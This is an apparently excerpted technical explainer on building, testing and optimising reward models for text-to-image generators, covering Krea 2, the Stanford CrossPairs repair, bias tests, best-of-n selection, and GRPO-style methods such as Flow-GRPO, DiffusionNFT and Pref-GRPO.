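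Votes on Arena agree with the overall result. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 points to 1,190 without vetoes and to 1,202 (± about 13) after averaging. The total gain of 69 points corresponds to winning about 60% of votes against the original. Ideogram 4 gained 19.5 points, or about 53% of votes, from a version with constraints and a text reward but no vetoes. The votes that trained the scorer also came from Arena, so these gains may not carry over to a product with different users.

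### Krea 2's preferences and rewards

Krea trained Krea 2, a family of image generators that it released in June 2026, on preferences in stages. The *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, explains that the team first trained the generator directly on a large set of synthetic preference pairs. Most pairs included at least one image from the current version of the generator, so the labels covered the kinds of images it was then producing.

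The next stage used only human judgements. Krea collected these in-house from people who knew the generator's strengths and faults, whereas Arena relied on a very large number of public votes. Krea's annotators should notice recurring faults that casual users miss, but they may also share the company's taste.

The team also fine-tuned a vision-language model on the preference data from this stage to score aesthetics. For reinforcement learning, the team combined that score with separate rewards for following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding structural faults. The prompt reward divides each request into requirements that a model can check, much like Arena's checklists.

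The team added a reward covering structural faults because a generator optimised only for aesthetics and prompt following could learn to make images that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. General-purpose vision-language models often missed these faults, so the team trained a dedicated scorer to detect them. Arena also identified the extra check it needed from a generator's failures.

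User feedback has a smaller role in Krea 2. A separate language model expands short prompts into detailed ones, and the team trained it partly on prompts from internal downvotes and bug reports. The feedback only supplied prompts, and other scorers, including one for diversity, rated the results, so the team never has to treat a missing downvote as approval.

In describing Krea 2's reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues give no reward weights or results with individual rewards removed. They report that the model ranked in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis text-to-image leaderboard, but that result reflects the whole system, including its training images and architecture. Krea 2 is therefore a useful example of a design, but it offers much less evidence than Arena's experiments about which parts of that design work.

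### Does mixing tastes make images bland?

All these methods pool feedback from several people. In a 2025 post about an earlier generator, FLUX.1 Krea, Krea argued that this is a mistake for aesthetics (quoted in *the rise of opinionated models*, 2025). Krea accepted that large and varied data help with text, anatomy and following the prompt, where there is a right answer. For style, it called mixing tastes "almost adversarial". It argued that if one user loves high-fashion photography and another prefers minimalist drawings, a generator trained on both users' preferences would satisfy neither.

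Mixing the votes of people with different tastes produces a bland winner only if enough of them find the compromise tolerable. Suppose half of a product's users give fashion photographs a score of 3 and minimalist drawings 0, while the other half do the reverse. If both groups give a compromise style a score of 2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that it wins 57% of votes against either of the other styles, although it is nobody's favourite. If both groups give it only 1, it wins 43%, and a scorer trained on the votes would favour the distinct styles.

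A reward model scores an image for a particular prompt, so it can learn to favour photographs when someone asks for fashion photography and simple lines when someone asks for a minimalist drawing. The conflict is most serious for prompts that leave the style open, such as "a portrait of a woman".

In the quoted passages, Krea supports the claim with its experience and the two-user example, not a controlled experiment. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) summarises the reported symptoms as simple symmetric compositions, softened textures and a collapse in colour grading. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the team found that fewer than a million carefully selected images worked better than large collections of mixed quality. That finding doesn't separate the effect of consistent taste from that of better images.

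The blog post adds three side-by-side examples, in which its author found pictures from FLUX.1 Krea less glossy than those from an OpenAI model. But the two generators differ in much more than whose preferences they learned. Krea's post also offers another explanation for the glossy look, reporting that LAION Aesthetics, a scorer that many developers use to select training images, strongly favours women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. A single biased scorer could spread that look even if developers didn't mix different people's tastes.

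Arena's experiments partly support the claim. When Ban and colleagues trained on pooled votes alone, the images drifted towards generic decoration, and even the version with checklists turned some illustrations into photographs. Those changes could come from either the average taste of Arena's users or errors in the scorer. To distinguish between these explanations, a team would have to train one scorer on labels from a group with a consistent taste and another on the same number of labels from a mixed group, then have both groups judge the resulting images.

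## Testing the reward model before training a generator on it

A reward model can make errors that don't show up on its training data, so a team needs to test it on other images and prompts before a generator is trained to optimise its score. Most of these tests take little compute because they only require scoring existing images.

### Preference accuracy on new prompts

Teams usually start by measuring preference accuracy on held-out comparisons. Guessing gives 50%, and disagreement between annotators keeps the highest achievable accuracy well below 100%. Teams should hold out whole prompts, not just pairs, because otherwise the same image can appear in both training and test pairs, and the reward model may already have learned that it tends to win.

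Xu and colleagues measured ImageReward's accuracy on 6,399 comparisons from 466 prompts. If those comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points. But each prompt supplied about 14 comparisons of the same few images. If ImageReward got either all or none of each prompt's comparisons right, the margin would be 4.3 points. The real margin is between these two figures, so a one-point lead over another scorer is weak evidence by itself that ImageReward is more accurate.

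A reward model's accuracy usually drops on a test set other than its own. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 74.0% on HPSv3's own test set and 59.4% on MMRB2, a benchmark with different prompts and generators. Two other teams measured 58.5% and 60.2% for HPSv3 on MMRB2, so the test setup alone can change the result by a percentage point or two.

The drop can be much larger on images from newer generators. For *PosterReward*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) built two sets of poster comparisons, one with images from FLUX, FLUX Krea and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the other with images from the stronger Seedream 3.0, Seedream 4.0 and Qwen-Image-Lightning. Four professional annotators reviewed each pair, and the team kept only the pairs on which at least three agreed.

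| Scorer | FLUX and Stable Diffusion posters | Seedream and Qwen posters |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| PickScore | 66.7% | 44.1% |
| HPSv2 | 70.8% | 43.7% |
| HPSv3 | 72.9% | 41.2% |
| PosterReward | 86.7% | 86.0% |

The Seedream and Qwen posters differ less in quality, which would pull accuracy down towards 50% but not below it. HPSv3 gave the higher score to the rejected poster in 58.8% of pairs, so reversing its scores would have made it more accurate. A generator trained on HPSv3's original scores would probably have learned to make worse posters.

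PosterReward scored 86.0% on posters from the same three generators as its training pairs, which makes that result less surprising. Its 86.7% on the other posters is better evidence, because its training pairs included none from those generators.

### Why average pairs say little about extreme images

Suppose 1% of a generator's images contain decorative but garbled lettering, and the scorer ranks every such image above all the normal ones. In a random pair, exactly one image has the fault about 2% of the time, so the fault can lower preference accuracy by at most 2 points. But in best-of-n sampling with n = 64, about 47% of prompts produce at least one faulty image, and the scorer selects a faulty image every time this happens. Reinforcement learning would make the fault more common, because it trains the generator to produce images that score highly.

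Test pairs also tend to be easier than the comparisons made in training. Many test pairs contain one image from a strong generator and one from a weak generator, while GRPO compares images that one generator made for one prompt. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) shows that CLIP and HPSv2.1 give such images nearly identical scores. GRPO usually divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the differences. Four images with scores of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283 produce the same training signal as four with scores of 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31. If the scorer's errors are around 0.001, then in the first case the generator learns mostly from those errors.

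A better test uses many images per prompt from the generator the team plans to train, and checks the highest-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues partly did this in a second test, which used eight images for each of 371 prompts to measure how well scorers picked out the best images and filtered out the worst. However, a training run examines far more than eight images.

### The Stanford test with one image and two prompts

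Two images generated from the same prompt often differ in style, sharpness and correctness. A scorer can do well on such pairs by favouring the prettier image, even if its score doesn't depend on whether the image matches the prompt. In November 2026, Su and colleagues at Stanford tested for this by scoring each image once with a correct description and once with an incorrect one, then counting how often the correct description scored higher.

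The researchers took the images and descriptions from existing benchmarks. Winoground, for example, uses captions that mention the same things in different arrangements. HPSv3 is a fine-tuned version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so they could also test the original model, before it was trained on human preferences. They asked it whether each picture was a good image of its description and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

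| Test | What differs within a pair | HPSv3 | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | The image, as in ordinary comparisons | 66.8% | 56.6% |
| Winoground | The arrangement described | 66.9% | 83.4% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped attributes | Which object has which attribute | 72.1% | 95.7% |
| WhatsUp | The position described | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| CVBench, counting | The number stated | 62.7% | 70.5% |
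| CountBench | The number stated, up to ten | 87.2% | 85.9% |

Preference training added about 10 points on ImageRewardDB, but average accuracy over all eight shared-image tests fell from 89.4% to 76.5%. The older scorers PickScore and ImageReward were even worse at judging positions, scoring 50.6% and 52.0% on WhatsUp, about the same as guessing.

These figures may overstate the damage, because each prompt's scores include an unknown constant that doesn't cancel when the prompts differ. A scorer could rank the images for every prompt perfectly and still fail this test if the wrong description had the higher constant. The base model answers a yes-or-no question, so this problem should affect it less.

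Su and colleagues used the smaller model Qwen3-2B to try several standard ways of preserving the base model's abilities. Changing fewer of its weights helped only slightly and reduced preference accuracy somewhat. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models didn't help. Directly training the model's "Yes" probability preserved most of its visual understanding, but preference accuracy was 2 points lower than with the usual method.

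### The repair with shared-image pairs

The researchers succeeded by adding training pairs in which the image is the same and only the prompt differs. They call these CrossPairs, and made 37,444 of them from five existing datasets without new human labels. They created the wrong description in each pair by changing a count by one, reversing a relation such as left and right, or swapping attributes, as in "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". CrossPairs made up 24% of the training mix, and ordinary ImageReward comparisons made up the rest.

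To see why this helps, split the score into two parts:

r(x, c) = a(x) + s(x, c)

Here a(x) is the image's average score over all prompts, which reflects its general appeal, and s(x, c) is the part that depends on how the image relates to the prompt. In a shared-image pair, a(x) appears on both sides and cancels. If c_w is the correct prompt and c_l the incorrect one, the loss becomes

−log sigmoid(s(x, c_w) − s(x, c_l))

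The scorer therefore can't lower this loss by favouring attractive images.

With the added pairs, average accuracy on the shared-image tests rose from 78.4% to 85.3%, almost matching the untrained Qwen3-2B's 85.4%. Preference accuracy on ImageRewardDB stayed at 66.3%, but accuracy on CVBench's questions about spatial relations fell from 78.9% to 74.5%.

Part of the overall gain may come from fixing the prompt constants, since shared-image pairs provide that information. MJ-Bench is a better test because people judged which of two generated images matched the same prompt, so the constants cancel. Accuracy on it still rose from 62.4% to 68.0%.

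The repaired scorer also led to images that followed their prompts more closely. On GenEval, it did 4.0% better on average than other scorers in best-of-n selection and 5.5% better in reinforcement learning. Its lead over the best competitor was smaller. With 50 images per prompt from FLUX.1-schnell, the repaired scorer's choices passed 78.1% of the time, compared with 75.7% for plain CLIP, which has no preference training.

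Neither preference accuracy nor a best-of-n trial would have given much warning of how differently the repaired and unrepaired scorers would perform in training. Both had a preference accuracy of 66.3%, and they differed only slightly in best-of-n selection. The researchers then used each to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning. The generator trained with the repaired scorer reached 61.5% on GenEval after 50 iterations, while the one trained with the unrepaired scorer fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50.

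These results come from automatic measures, so they don't establish that people preferred the images. Su and colleagues also used the same data mixture throughout, and the right share of shared-image pairs for a larger scorer is still unknown.

### When extra detail lowers the score

A scoring model can also give an image a lower score for showing more than the prompt mentions. Ba, Zhang and colleagues reported this in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (ICCV 2025) for images made from short prompts that a language model had expanded. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the expanded prompts raised the average aesthetic score from 6.56 to 6.78, but ImageReward's average score fell from 0.955 to 0.914 and CLIP's from 0.340 to 0.326.

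Their explanation treats CLIP's score as roughly the information that image v and text t share, divided by a term that grows with the total information in each:

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t)·I(v))

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information, the image contains 6, and they share 3. The score is 3/√(4 × 6) = 0.61. If the generator adds 3 units of background detail, the image still shows everything it did before, but the score falls to 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.50. This formula is an approximation, and CLIP does not actually calculate it.

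Ba and colleagues propose two scores. The ICT (image-contained-text) score measures how much of the prompt the image shows. To make its training labels, they divide the CLIP similarity by a threshold and cap the result at 1, and they give images from refined prompts the full 1. Extra detail then doesn't lower the score. The HP (high-preference) score measures the appeal of the image alone, without the prompt. They can use either score by itself or multiply the two.

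On pairs that users had judged, the combined score was less accurate than PickScore (66.4% against 74.8%), although its average accuracy was higher (88.8% against 79.0%). The higher average is misleading because it came from pairs containing a refined-prompt image, which the researchers assumed to be better instead of asking people. The combined score chose that image every time, which suggests that it had learned to recognise some distinguishing feature of refined-prompt images. PickScore also scored the refined-prompt image above the user's choice in 75% of cases, and its average in the Stable Diffusion test had dropped by only 0.1%. The evidence that scorers mark down detailed images is therefore much stronger for CLIP than for PickScore.

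The new scores still worked well as rewards. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts, and the generator trained on the HP score won 70.9% of comparisons against the original. The one trained on the combined score won 71.4% against a generator trained on PickScore, even though PickScore predicted users' choices more accurately.

Extra detail is sometimes unwanted, though, like the wooden horse in Arena's experiment. Tests should include prompts that leave room for invention and prompts that don't.

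### Brightness, noise and style

To test a reward model's sensitivity to colour and noise, a team can edit an image slightly, score it again, and compare the change in score with the usual spread of scores for one prompt. HPSv3's standard deviation on Qwen-Image pictures was 2.79, so if 10% more saturation added 1.4 points, that edit alone would raise the score by about half a standard deviation.

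A higher score may be correct, because a dull photograph can look better with more colour. The team therefore has to make the edit at several strengths and ask people to judge the results too. The warning sign is a score that keeps rising after people start to prefer the original. Edits that should lower the score, such as an added finger, are also worth including.

Ban and colleagues trained Arena's scorer with small colour and noise edits, but generators still drifted towards photorealism, even on prompts that explicitly asked for a cartoon. Small changes to the pixels evidently don't protect against a bias in style, which needs a separate test. Take a cartoon and a photograph of a fox, and score both with the prompt c₁, "a cartoon of a fox", and the prompt c₂, "a photo of a fox". Then calculate

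[r(cartoon, c₁) − r(photo, c₁)] − [r(cartoon, c₂) − r(photo, c₂)]

Each image's general appeal and each prompt's constant cancel, so a positive result means the scorer responds to the requested style. The first bracket must also be positive. Otherwise, the photograph outscores the cartoon even when the user asked for a cartoon, and training will reward the wrong image.

### Bias about the people shown

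Accuracy on held-out comparisons can't reveal a bias that the annotators share, because a reward model that copies the bias will agree with them more often. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of faces that were all presented as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. They did so even when asked to judge only image fidelity, though the effect was weaker than when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

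The researchers then edited 100 faces, changing 40 attributes one at a time, and scored the resulting 16,000 images. The correlation between the strength of the "attractive" edit and the score was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.30 for ImageReward. Because the edits might also have changed image quality, they tested HPSv3 on two collections of real photographs. The correlation was 0.35 in both, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores.

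Mannering and colleagues removed much of this by adjusting each score for the face's estimated attractiveness. They fitted the adjustment on 1,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the correlation for HPSv3 fell from 0.33 to 0.09 on 9,000 others. The method needs a second network to estimate attractiveness, and a generator could presumably learn to exploit that network's errors too.

Testing a reward model for racial or gender bias requires sets of images that match in everything except the person's race or gender. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used three such collections. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest". For prompts about an occupation, the reward models tended to favour images of the gender that holds most of those jobs in the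 United States. Some of the matched images also differ in details such as earrings or background, but the racial rankings were consistent across the collections.

Their study also shows how to test a scorer under optimisation without training anything. They kept the generator fixed and adjusted only its starting noise to raise the score. This can change the apparent race of the person in the picture even though the prompt doesn't mention race. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) offers a simpler template for making test images, with prompts that vary only the ethnicity and gender of someone doing an everyday activity such as baking.

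### Deliberately unattractive art

Some users want a picture that is bleak, smudged or badly lit. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model rewrite them to request faults that scorers usually penalise. They then scored two images against each rewritten prompt, one made from the original caption and one that showed the requested faults.

In one example, the prompt asked for a noisy, poorly lit image with little background detail. HPSv3 scored an ordinary picture at 11.56 and one that followed the prompt at 0.17. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means the ordinary picture would win more than 99.99% of votes. This preference comes partly from HPSv3's training data, because the annotators were told not to judge only by how well an image matched the prompt.

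Guo and colleagues also report that Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI images can score 10 to 15. This comparison is weaker evidence, because scores for different prompts aren't measured from the same zero point.

### A short acceptance procedure

The cut-offs below are rules of thumb, not findings from these studies.

| Test | Images | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | 1,000 new comparisons on new prompts, made with the generator to be trained and with stronger ones | Accuracy is below 55% overall, or below 50% on any subject that matters to the product |
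| Highest scores | 64 images for each of 200 prompts; people compare the top-scoring image with a random one | The top image wins less than 57% of the time, or one fault keeps appearing among the winners |
| Reading the prompt | Shared-image pairs, plus image pairs in which only one matches the prompt | The scorer does much worse than its base model on both |
| Edits | Changes to colour, noise and style at several strengths, and added structural faults | The score keeps rising after people prefer the original, or faults don't lower it |
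| People | Matched sets that vary race, gender, age and attractiveness | One group consistently scores higher on prompts that don't mention the attribute |
| Unusual requests | Plain, bleak or rough images that follow the prompt, paired with polished ones that don't | The polished images usually win |

The 55% and 57% limits allow for sampling error, which is about 3 points for 1,000 independent comparisons and 7 points for 200. If the scorer fails a test, it may need new training data, a separate check on the weak point or a narrower use.

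A scorer that passes should still go through a short training run before the full one, with regular checks on a measure that the scorer doesn't influence. In the Stanford experiment, 50 iterations were enough to separate two scorers that had looked equally good on held-out preferences.

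## Training or selecting images by the score

Once a scorer has passed its tests, a team can use it to choose among finished images or to train the generator. Choosing can only find good images that the generator already makes. Training can change the generator's output much more, towards images that people like or images that score well only because of the scorer's errors.

### Best-of-16 with a noisy scorer

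Suppose that the true quality of a generator's images for one prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same spread, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. In best-of-16, the winning image's expected score is therefore

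1.766 × √2 = 2.50

Quality accounts for half of the variance in the scores, so the winner's expected quality is half its expected score, or 1.25. A perfect scorer would pick an image with an expected quality of 1.77. Using 64 images raises the expected score to 3.31 and the expected quality to about 1.66, but takes four times as much compute.

Errors with heavier tails make this worse. Under the normal distribution above, an error larger than 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million images. Under a heavy-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), it occurs about once in 620. Such an error is rare among 16 images, but there is an 80% chance of at least one among 1,000, and an image whose score is that much too high will usually be selected. Its quality is close to that of a randomly picked image. As n grows, the selected image's score keeps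 rising while its expected quality falls back towards zero.

The same problem can affect training. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward has heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any better than the original, even under a KL penalty. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so the result is more a warning than a description of current scorers.

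Selecting by score is less reliable for images unlike the scorer's training data, even when the scorer's errors are normally distributed. If quality has standard deviation 1 and the error has standard deviation σ, an image that scores s above average has an expected quality of s/(1 + σ²) above average. A score of 3 above average therefore implies a quality of 2.4 for familiar images with σ = 0.5, but only 0.6 for unfamiliar images with σ = 2. Scores for unfamiliar images are also more spread out, so these images get the highest score more often than they should. If the scorer consistently overrates an unfamiliar style, the highest-scoring image can be worse than an average one.

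### What selection costs compared with training

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared best-of-16 sampling from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with single images from a version trained by reinforcement learning. The training reward came from an object detector that checked the image's contents, not from a learned preference score. The 398 test prompts asked for particular objects, counts, colours and positions, and an image counted as correct if two automatic judges both passed it.

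| Method | Correct images |
|---|---|
| One image from the original generator | 41.2% |
| Best-of-16, chosen by PickScore | 46.5% |
| Best-of-16, chosen by a vision-language model | 58.8% |
| Best-of-16, chosen by a perfect picker | 75.6% |
| One image from the trained generator | 68.0% |

For about three quarters of the prompts, at least one of the 16 images was correct, but PickScore chose a correct image for fewer than half, only slightly more often than random selection would. PickScore was trained on people's overall choices, so a test of correctness alone is not the test it is best suited to.

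People who checked the images found a smaller gap, judging 70.4% of the vision-language model's picks correct and 75.9% of the trained generator's images. A second vision-language model, used as a judge, accepted 34.7% of the incorrect picks but only 18.8% of the trained generator's incorrect images. Choosing the image with the highest of 16 scores had favoured mistakes that vision-language models overlook.

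Selection also can't provide the kind of image the generator almost never draws. On prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, people found a correct image among eight from the original generator for 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained generator was correct for 92%. On the other prompts, about three images from the original generator were enough to match a single image from the trained one.

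Best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds of computing per prompt, 16.4 times as long as generating one image. Training takes a lot of computing at the start but adds none to each image afterwards. Bhatnagar calculates that using the trained model instead of best-of-16 makes up for every 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts.

### Passing gradients through the scorer

A reward model is a neural network, so a developer can calculate how a small change to any part of an image would change its score. Reward feedback learning (ReFL), which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, uses these rates of change, called gradients, to train the generator directly.

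The method depends on scoring an image before it is finished. With 40 denoising steps, ImageReward gave uniformly low scores to images predicted from the first 15 steps, but after step 30 it could generally separate good results from bad ones. ReFL therefore runs the generator up to a random step between 30 and 40 without recording gradients. It takes one more step with gradients switched on, predicts the finished image x̂ from there, and minimises

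loss = λ·φ(r(x̂, c))

where φ turns a high score into a low loss and λ sets the strength. Training only through the very last step was unstable and gave bad results. ReFL also alternates these updates with ordinary training on captioned images, to slow overfitting.

DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), which Clark, Vicol and colleagues published later in 2023, passes the gradient back through all the denoising steps, or through a chosen number of the last ones. Passing it through more steps lets the score influence the image's layout as well as its detail, but takes more computation.

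Gradient methods optimise the score strongly and precisely because the scorer's gradient shows which way to change each colour value in an image. For a 512 × 512 colour image, the gradient has 786,432 components, whereas reinforcement learning uses a single number. The gradient is just as detailed when the scorer is wrong, so it can quickly lead to textures or colours that raise the score without improving the picture. Gradient methods also can't use rewards that have no useful gradient, such as a count of detected objects.

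### Reinforcement learning from the score alone

DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), which Black, Janner and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the finished image's score. It treats each denoising step as a decision. A diffusion model can add some randomness at each step, so every step has a probability. Training makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely.

Flow models normally follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the image, which leaves no random decisions to reinforce. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding noise during sampling. With t running from 0 (noise) to 1 (image), a step of size Δ becomes

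x_(t + Δ) = x_t + Δ·[v − σ²·ε̂ / (2(1 − t))] + σ·√Δ·z

Here v is the predicted direction, z is fresh noise, σ sets its strength, and ε̂ = x_t − t·v is the generator's estimate of the noise still in the picture. The middle term removes some of the old noise to offset the new noise. With small enough steps, the generator produces the same distribution of images as before, but each step is now random.

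One round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator makes a group of G images for one prompt. Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps per image instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times faster without reducing the final reward.
2. The scorer gives each image a score, r_i.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. The result is the image's advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / sd.
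4. For each denoising step, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ between the step's probability under the updated generator and its probability under the generator that made the image. It then adjusts the weights to increase the average of min(ρ·A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)·A_i), minus a KL penalty.
5. The updated generator makes new images, and the process repeats.

At each step in generating a lighthouse picture, the added noise pushes the picture slightly away from where the generator was heading. If the picture has a positive advantage, the update moves the generator's prediction towards where the picture went, and if the advantage is negative, it moves the prediction the other way. Clipping limits how much each round can change the generator. For example, if δ is 0.1, a step from a picture with a positive advantage gives no further push once that step has become 10% more likely.

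Best-of-n selection can make any particular image at most n times as likely as before. This limit applies only to one round of training, since the next round starts from the updated generator. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so it can teach a generator to draw what it almost never drew, but it can also make a rare exploit of the score common.

With PickScore as the reward, Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's average PickScore on test prompts from 21.72 to 23.31. The average score from ImageReward, which was not used in training, rose from 0.87 to 1.28. The two scorers reward many of the same qualities, so the ImageReward gain is weaker evidence that the images improved than human votes would be.

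### Which denoising steps to train

The scorer rates only the finished image, so its score doesn't show how much each generation step contributed. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, explain that most methods give every step the same final score. They argue that this gives noisy guidance to the earliest steps, before the picture has any clear structure, and encourages overfitting to small details in the last steps. Their method starts training once the picture's match to the prompt has stabilised and stops when the score levels off.

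For Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, Xu, Gao and colleagues also found that training on all 40 steps led to over-optimisation within a few iterations. They concentrated on the early, noisy steps instead, because these set the overall layout. Both teams avoided the last steps but disagreed about the first ones, so the best range probably depends on the generator and reward.

### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT, the algorithm behind Arena's results, avoids calculating the probability of each step. It takes a finished image, mixes it with fresh noise as in ordinary training, and asks the generator to predict the direction v from the noise to the image. It converts the image's advantage into a weight w between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means average for the group. Ban and colleagues write the loss as

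loss = w·‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − w)·‖v⁻ − v‖²

v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_new

v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_new

where v_old is the prediction of the generator that made the image, v_new is the current prediction and β sets the strength. For a single image, working through the algebra shows that the loss is lowest at

v_new = v_old + ((2w − 1)/β)·(v − v_old)

Training moves the prediction towards the best image in a group (w = 1) and away from the worst (w = 0). An average image leaves the prediction unchanged. Ordinary training on high-scoring images would only move the prediction towards those images.

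DiffusionNFT needs only finished images, so the generator can keep its usual sampling method. Its β sets the step size, unlike the β of the KL penalty, and a larger value makes the updates smaller. The weight w still comes from scores compared within a group, so any weakness in that comparison also affects DiffusionNFT.

### How tiny differences become large rewards

The division in step 3 of GRPO hides how far apart the scores were, as with the CLIP scores mentioned earlier. Take two groups of four lighthouse pictures:

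| | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear differences | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.707 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Tiny differences | 4.01, 4.00, 4.00, 3.99 | 4 | 0.00707 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

If the scorer's typical error is 0.1, the ranking in the first group is probably right and the ranking in the second is close to random. The division doesn't make either ranking less accurate, but it gives the unreliable group as much influence on the generator as the reliable one. Random errors partly cancel over many groups, while a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for darker images, adds up.

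The size of the problem depends on the implementation. *CANDOR* (2026) notes that Flow-GRPO's code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, although the published formula uses the group's. If the two groups above formed one batch, the batch's standard deviation would be 0.50. The first group's highest advantage would become 2.00 and the second's only 0.02. Using the batch's standard deviation helps less if the scores in every group are close together, because it then shrinks too.

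Another option is to skip the division. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes Dr.GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the average, so the second group's advantages are +0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01. The size of each update then depends on the reward's scale, and prompts with widely spread scores have the most influence. Xu, Gao and colleagues instead filter the prompts before training. They generate a group of images for each prompt and drop the prompt if the gap between the highest and lowest reward is too small. This check uses the original generator, so it won't catch groups whose scores bunch together later in training.

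### Pref-GRPO's win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame these inflated differences for over-optimisation and call them an "illusory advantage". In their method, a vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

w_i = wins / (G − 1)

Four images in a clear order get win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates are more spread out than raw scores and less sensitive to small errors. They also argue that comparing two similar images is easier than scoring each one accurately.

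The first part of the argument is incomplete, because Pref-GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation. Any four images in a clear order get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, no matter how much they differ. Win rates do limit the influence of one extreme score. In a group of eight, a single outlier can reach an advantage of 2.65 under ordinary scoring, but with win rates the top image in a consistent ranking gets only 1.53.

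The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev with eight images per prompt. In one run, they kept the original scorer, UnifiedReward, but converted its scores into win rates, which separates the effect of using win rates from the effect of changing the scorer.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 |
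| UnifiedReward's scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 |
| Direct comparisons (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 |

On UniGenBench, the team's own test of how well images follow their prompts, Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward's scores by 5.84 points. Switching to win rates accounts for only 0.70 of those points. The other 5.14 came from using a better scorer, a model that compares images directly. Wang and colleagues consider the switch to win rates the main source of stability because it greatly reduced a drift towards dark pictures in their examples, and they may be right about the drift.

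Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the UniGenBench results, and its judgements matched the majority of five people on 83% of 400 checks. The study reports no human vote on whether Pref-GRPO's images were better than the others. The method tolerated some mistakes, since reversing a random 10% of comparisons during training lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.92.

The extra comparisons added a moderate amount of time. With eight images per group, a training step needed 112 comparisons instead of 32 separate scores, and computing the rewards took 7 seconds instead of 3. With 16 images, a step needed 480 comparisons instead of 64 scores, and computing the rewards took 22 seconds instead of 5. These times are for a setup with four GPUs devoted to the reward model.

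### Normalising several rewards

Adding raw rewards gives the most influence to whichever has the widest range. Suppose three posters get aesthetic scores of 12, 10 and 8, and text-accuracy scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The sums are 12.2, 10.5 and 8.8, so the poster with the worst text wins easily. For Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, Xu, Gao and colleagues normalise each reward within the prompt's group before adding them:

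A_i = Σ_k w_k·(R_k(x_i, c) − μ_k) / σ_k

R_k is the k-th reward, μ_k and σ_k are its average and standard deviation in the group, and the weights w_k add up to 1. In the example, the aesthetic scores become +1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the text scores become −1.22, 0 and +1.22. With equal weights they cancel. With a weight of 0.6 on text, the poster with the best text wins. The weights now reflect the team's priorities, which can vary by subject. Qwen's team gave portrait quality more weight for portraits and the match to the prompt more weight for typography.

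This stops a reward from dominating just because its scale is larger, but it brings back the problem of tiny differences within each reward. If the text scores were 0.499, 0.500 and 0.501, they would have the same influence as before, even though the posters' text was almost equally accurate. A reward that barely distinguishes the images can then cancel out one that distinguishes them clearly.

*APE* (2026) describes an additional step in GDPO, the method that Qwen's formula follows. After normalising each reward within the group and adding the results, GDPO normalises the totals across the batch. This keeps the size of the updates steady when a team adds or removes rewards.

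### Training on pairs without a separate scorer

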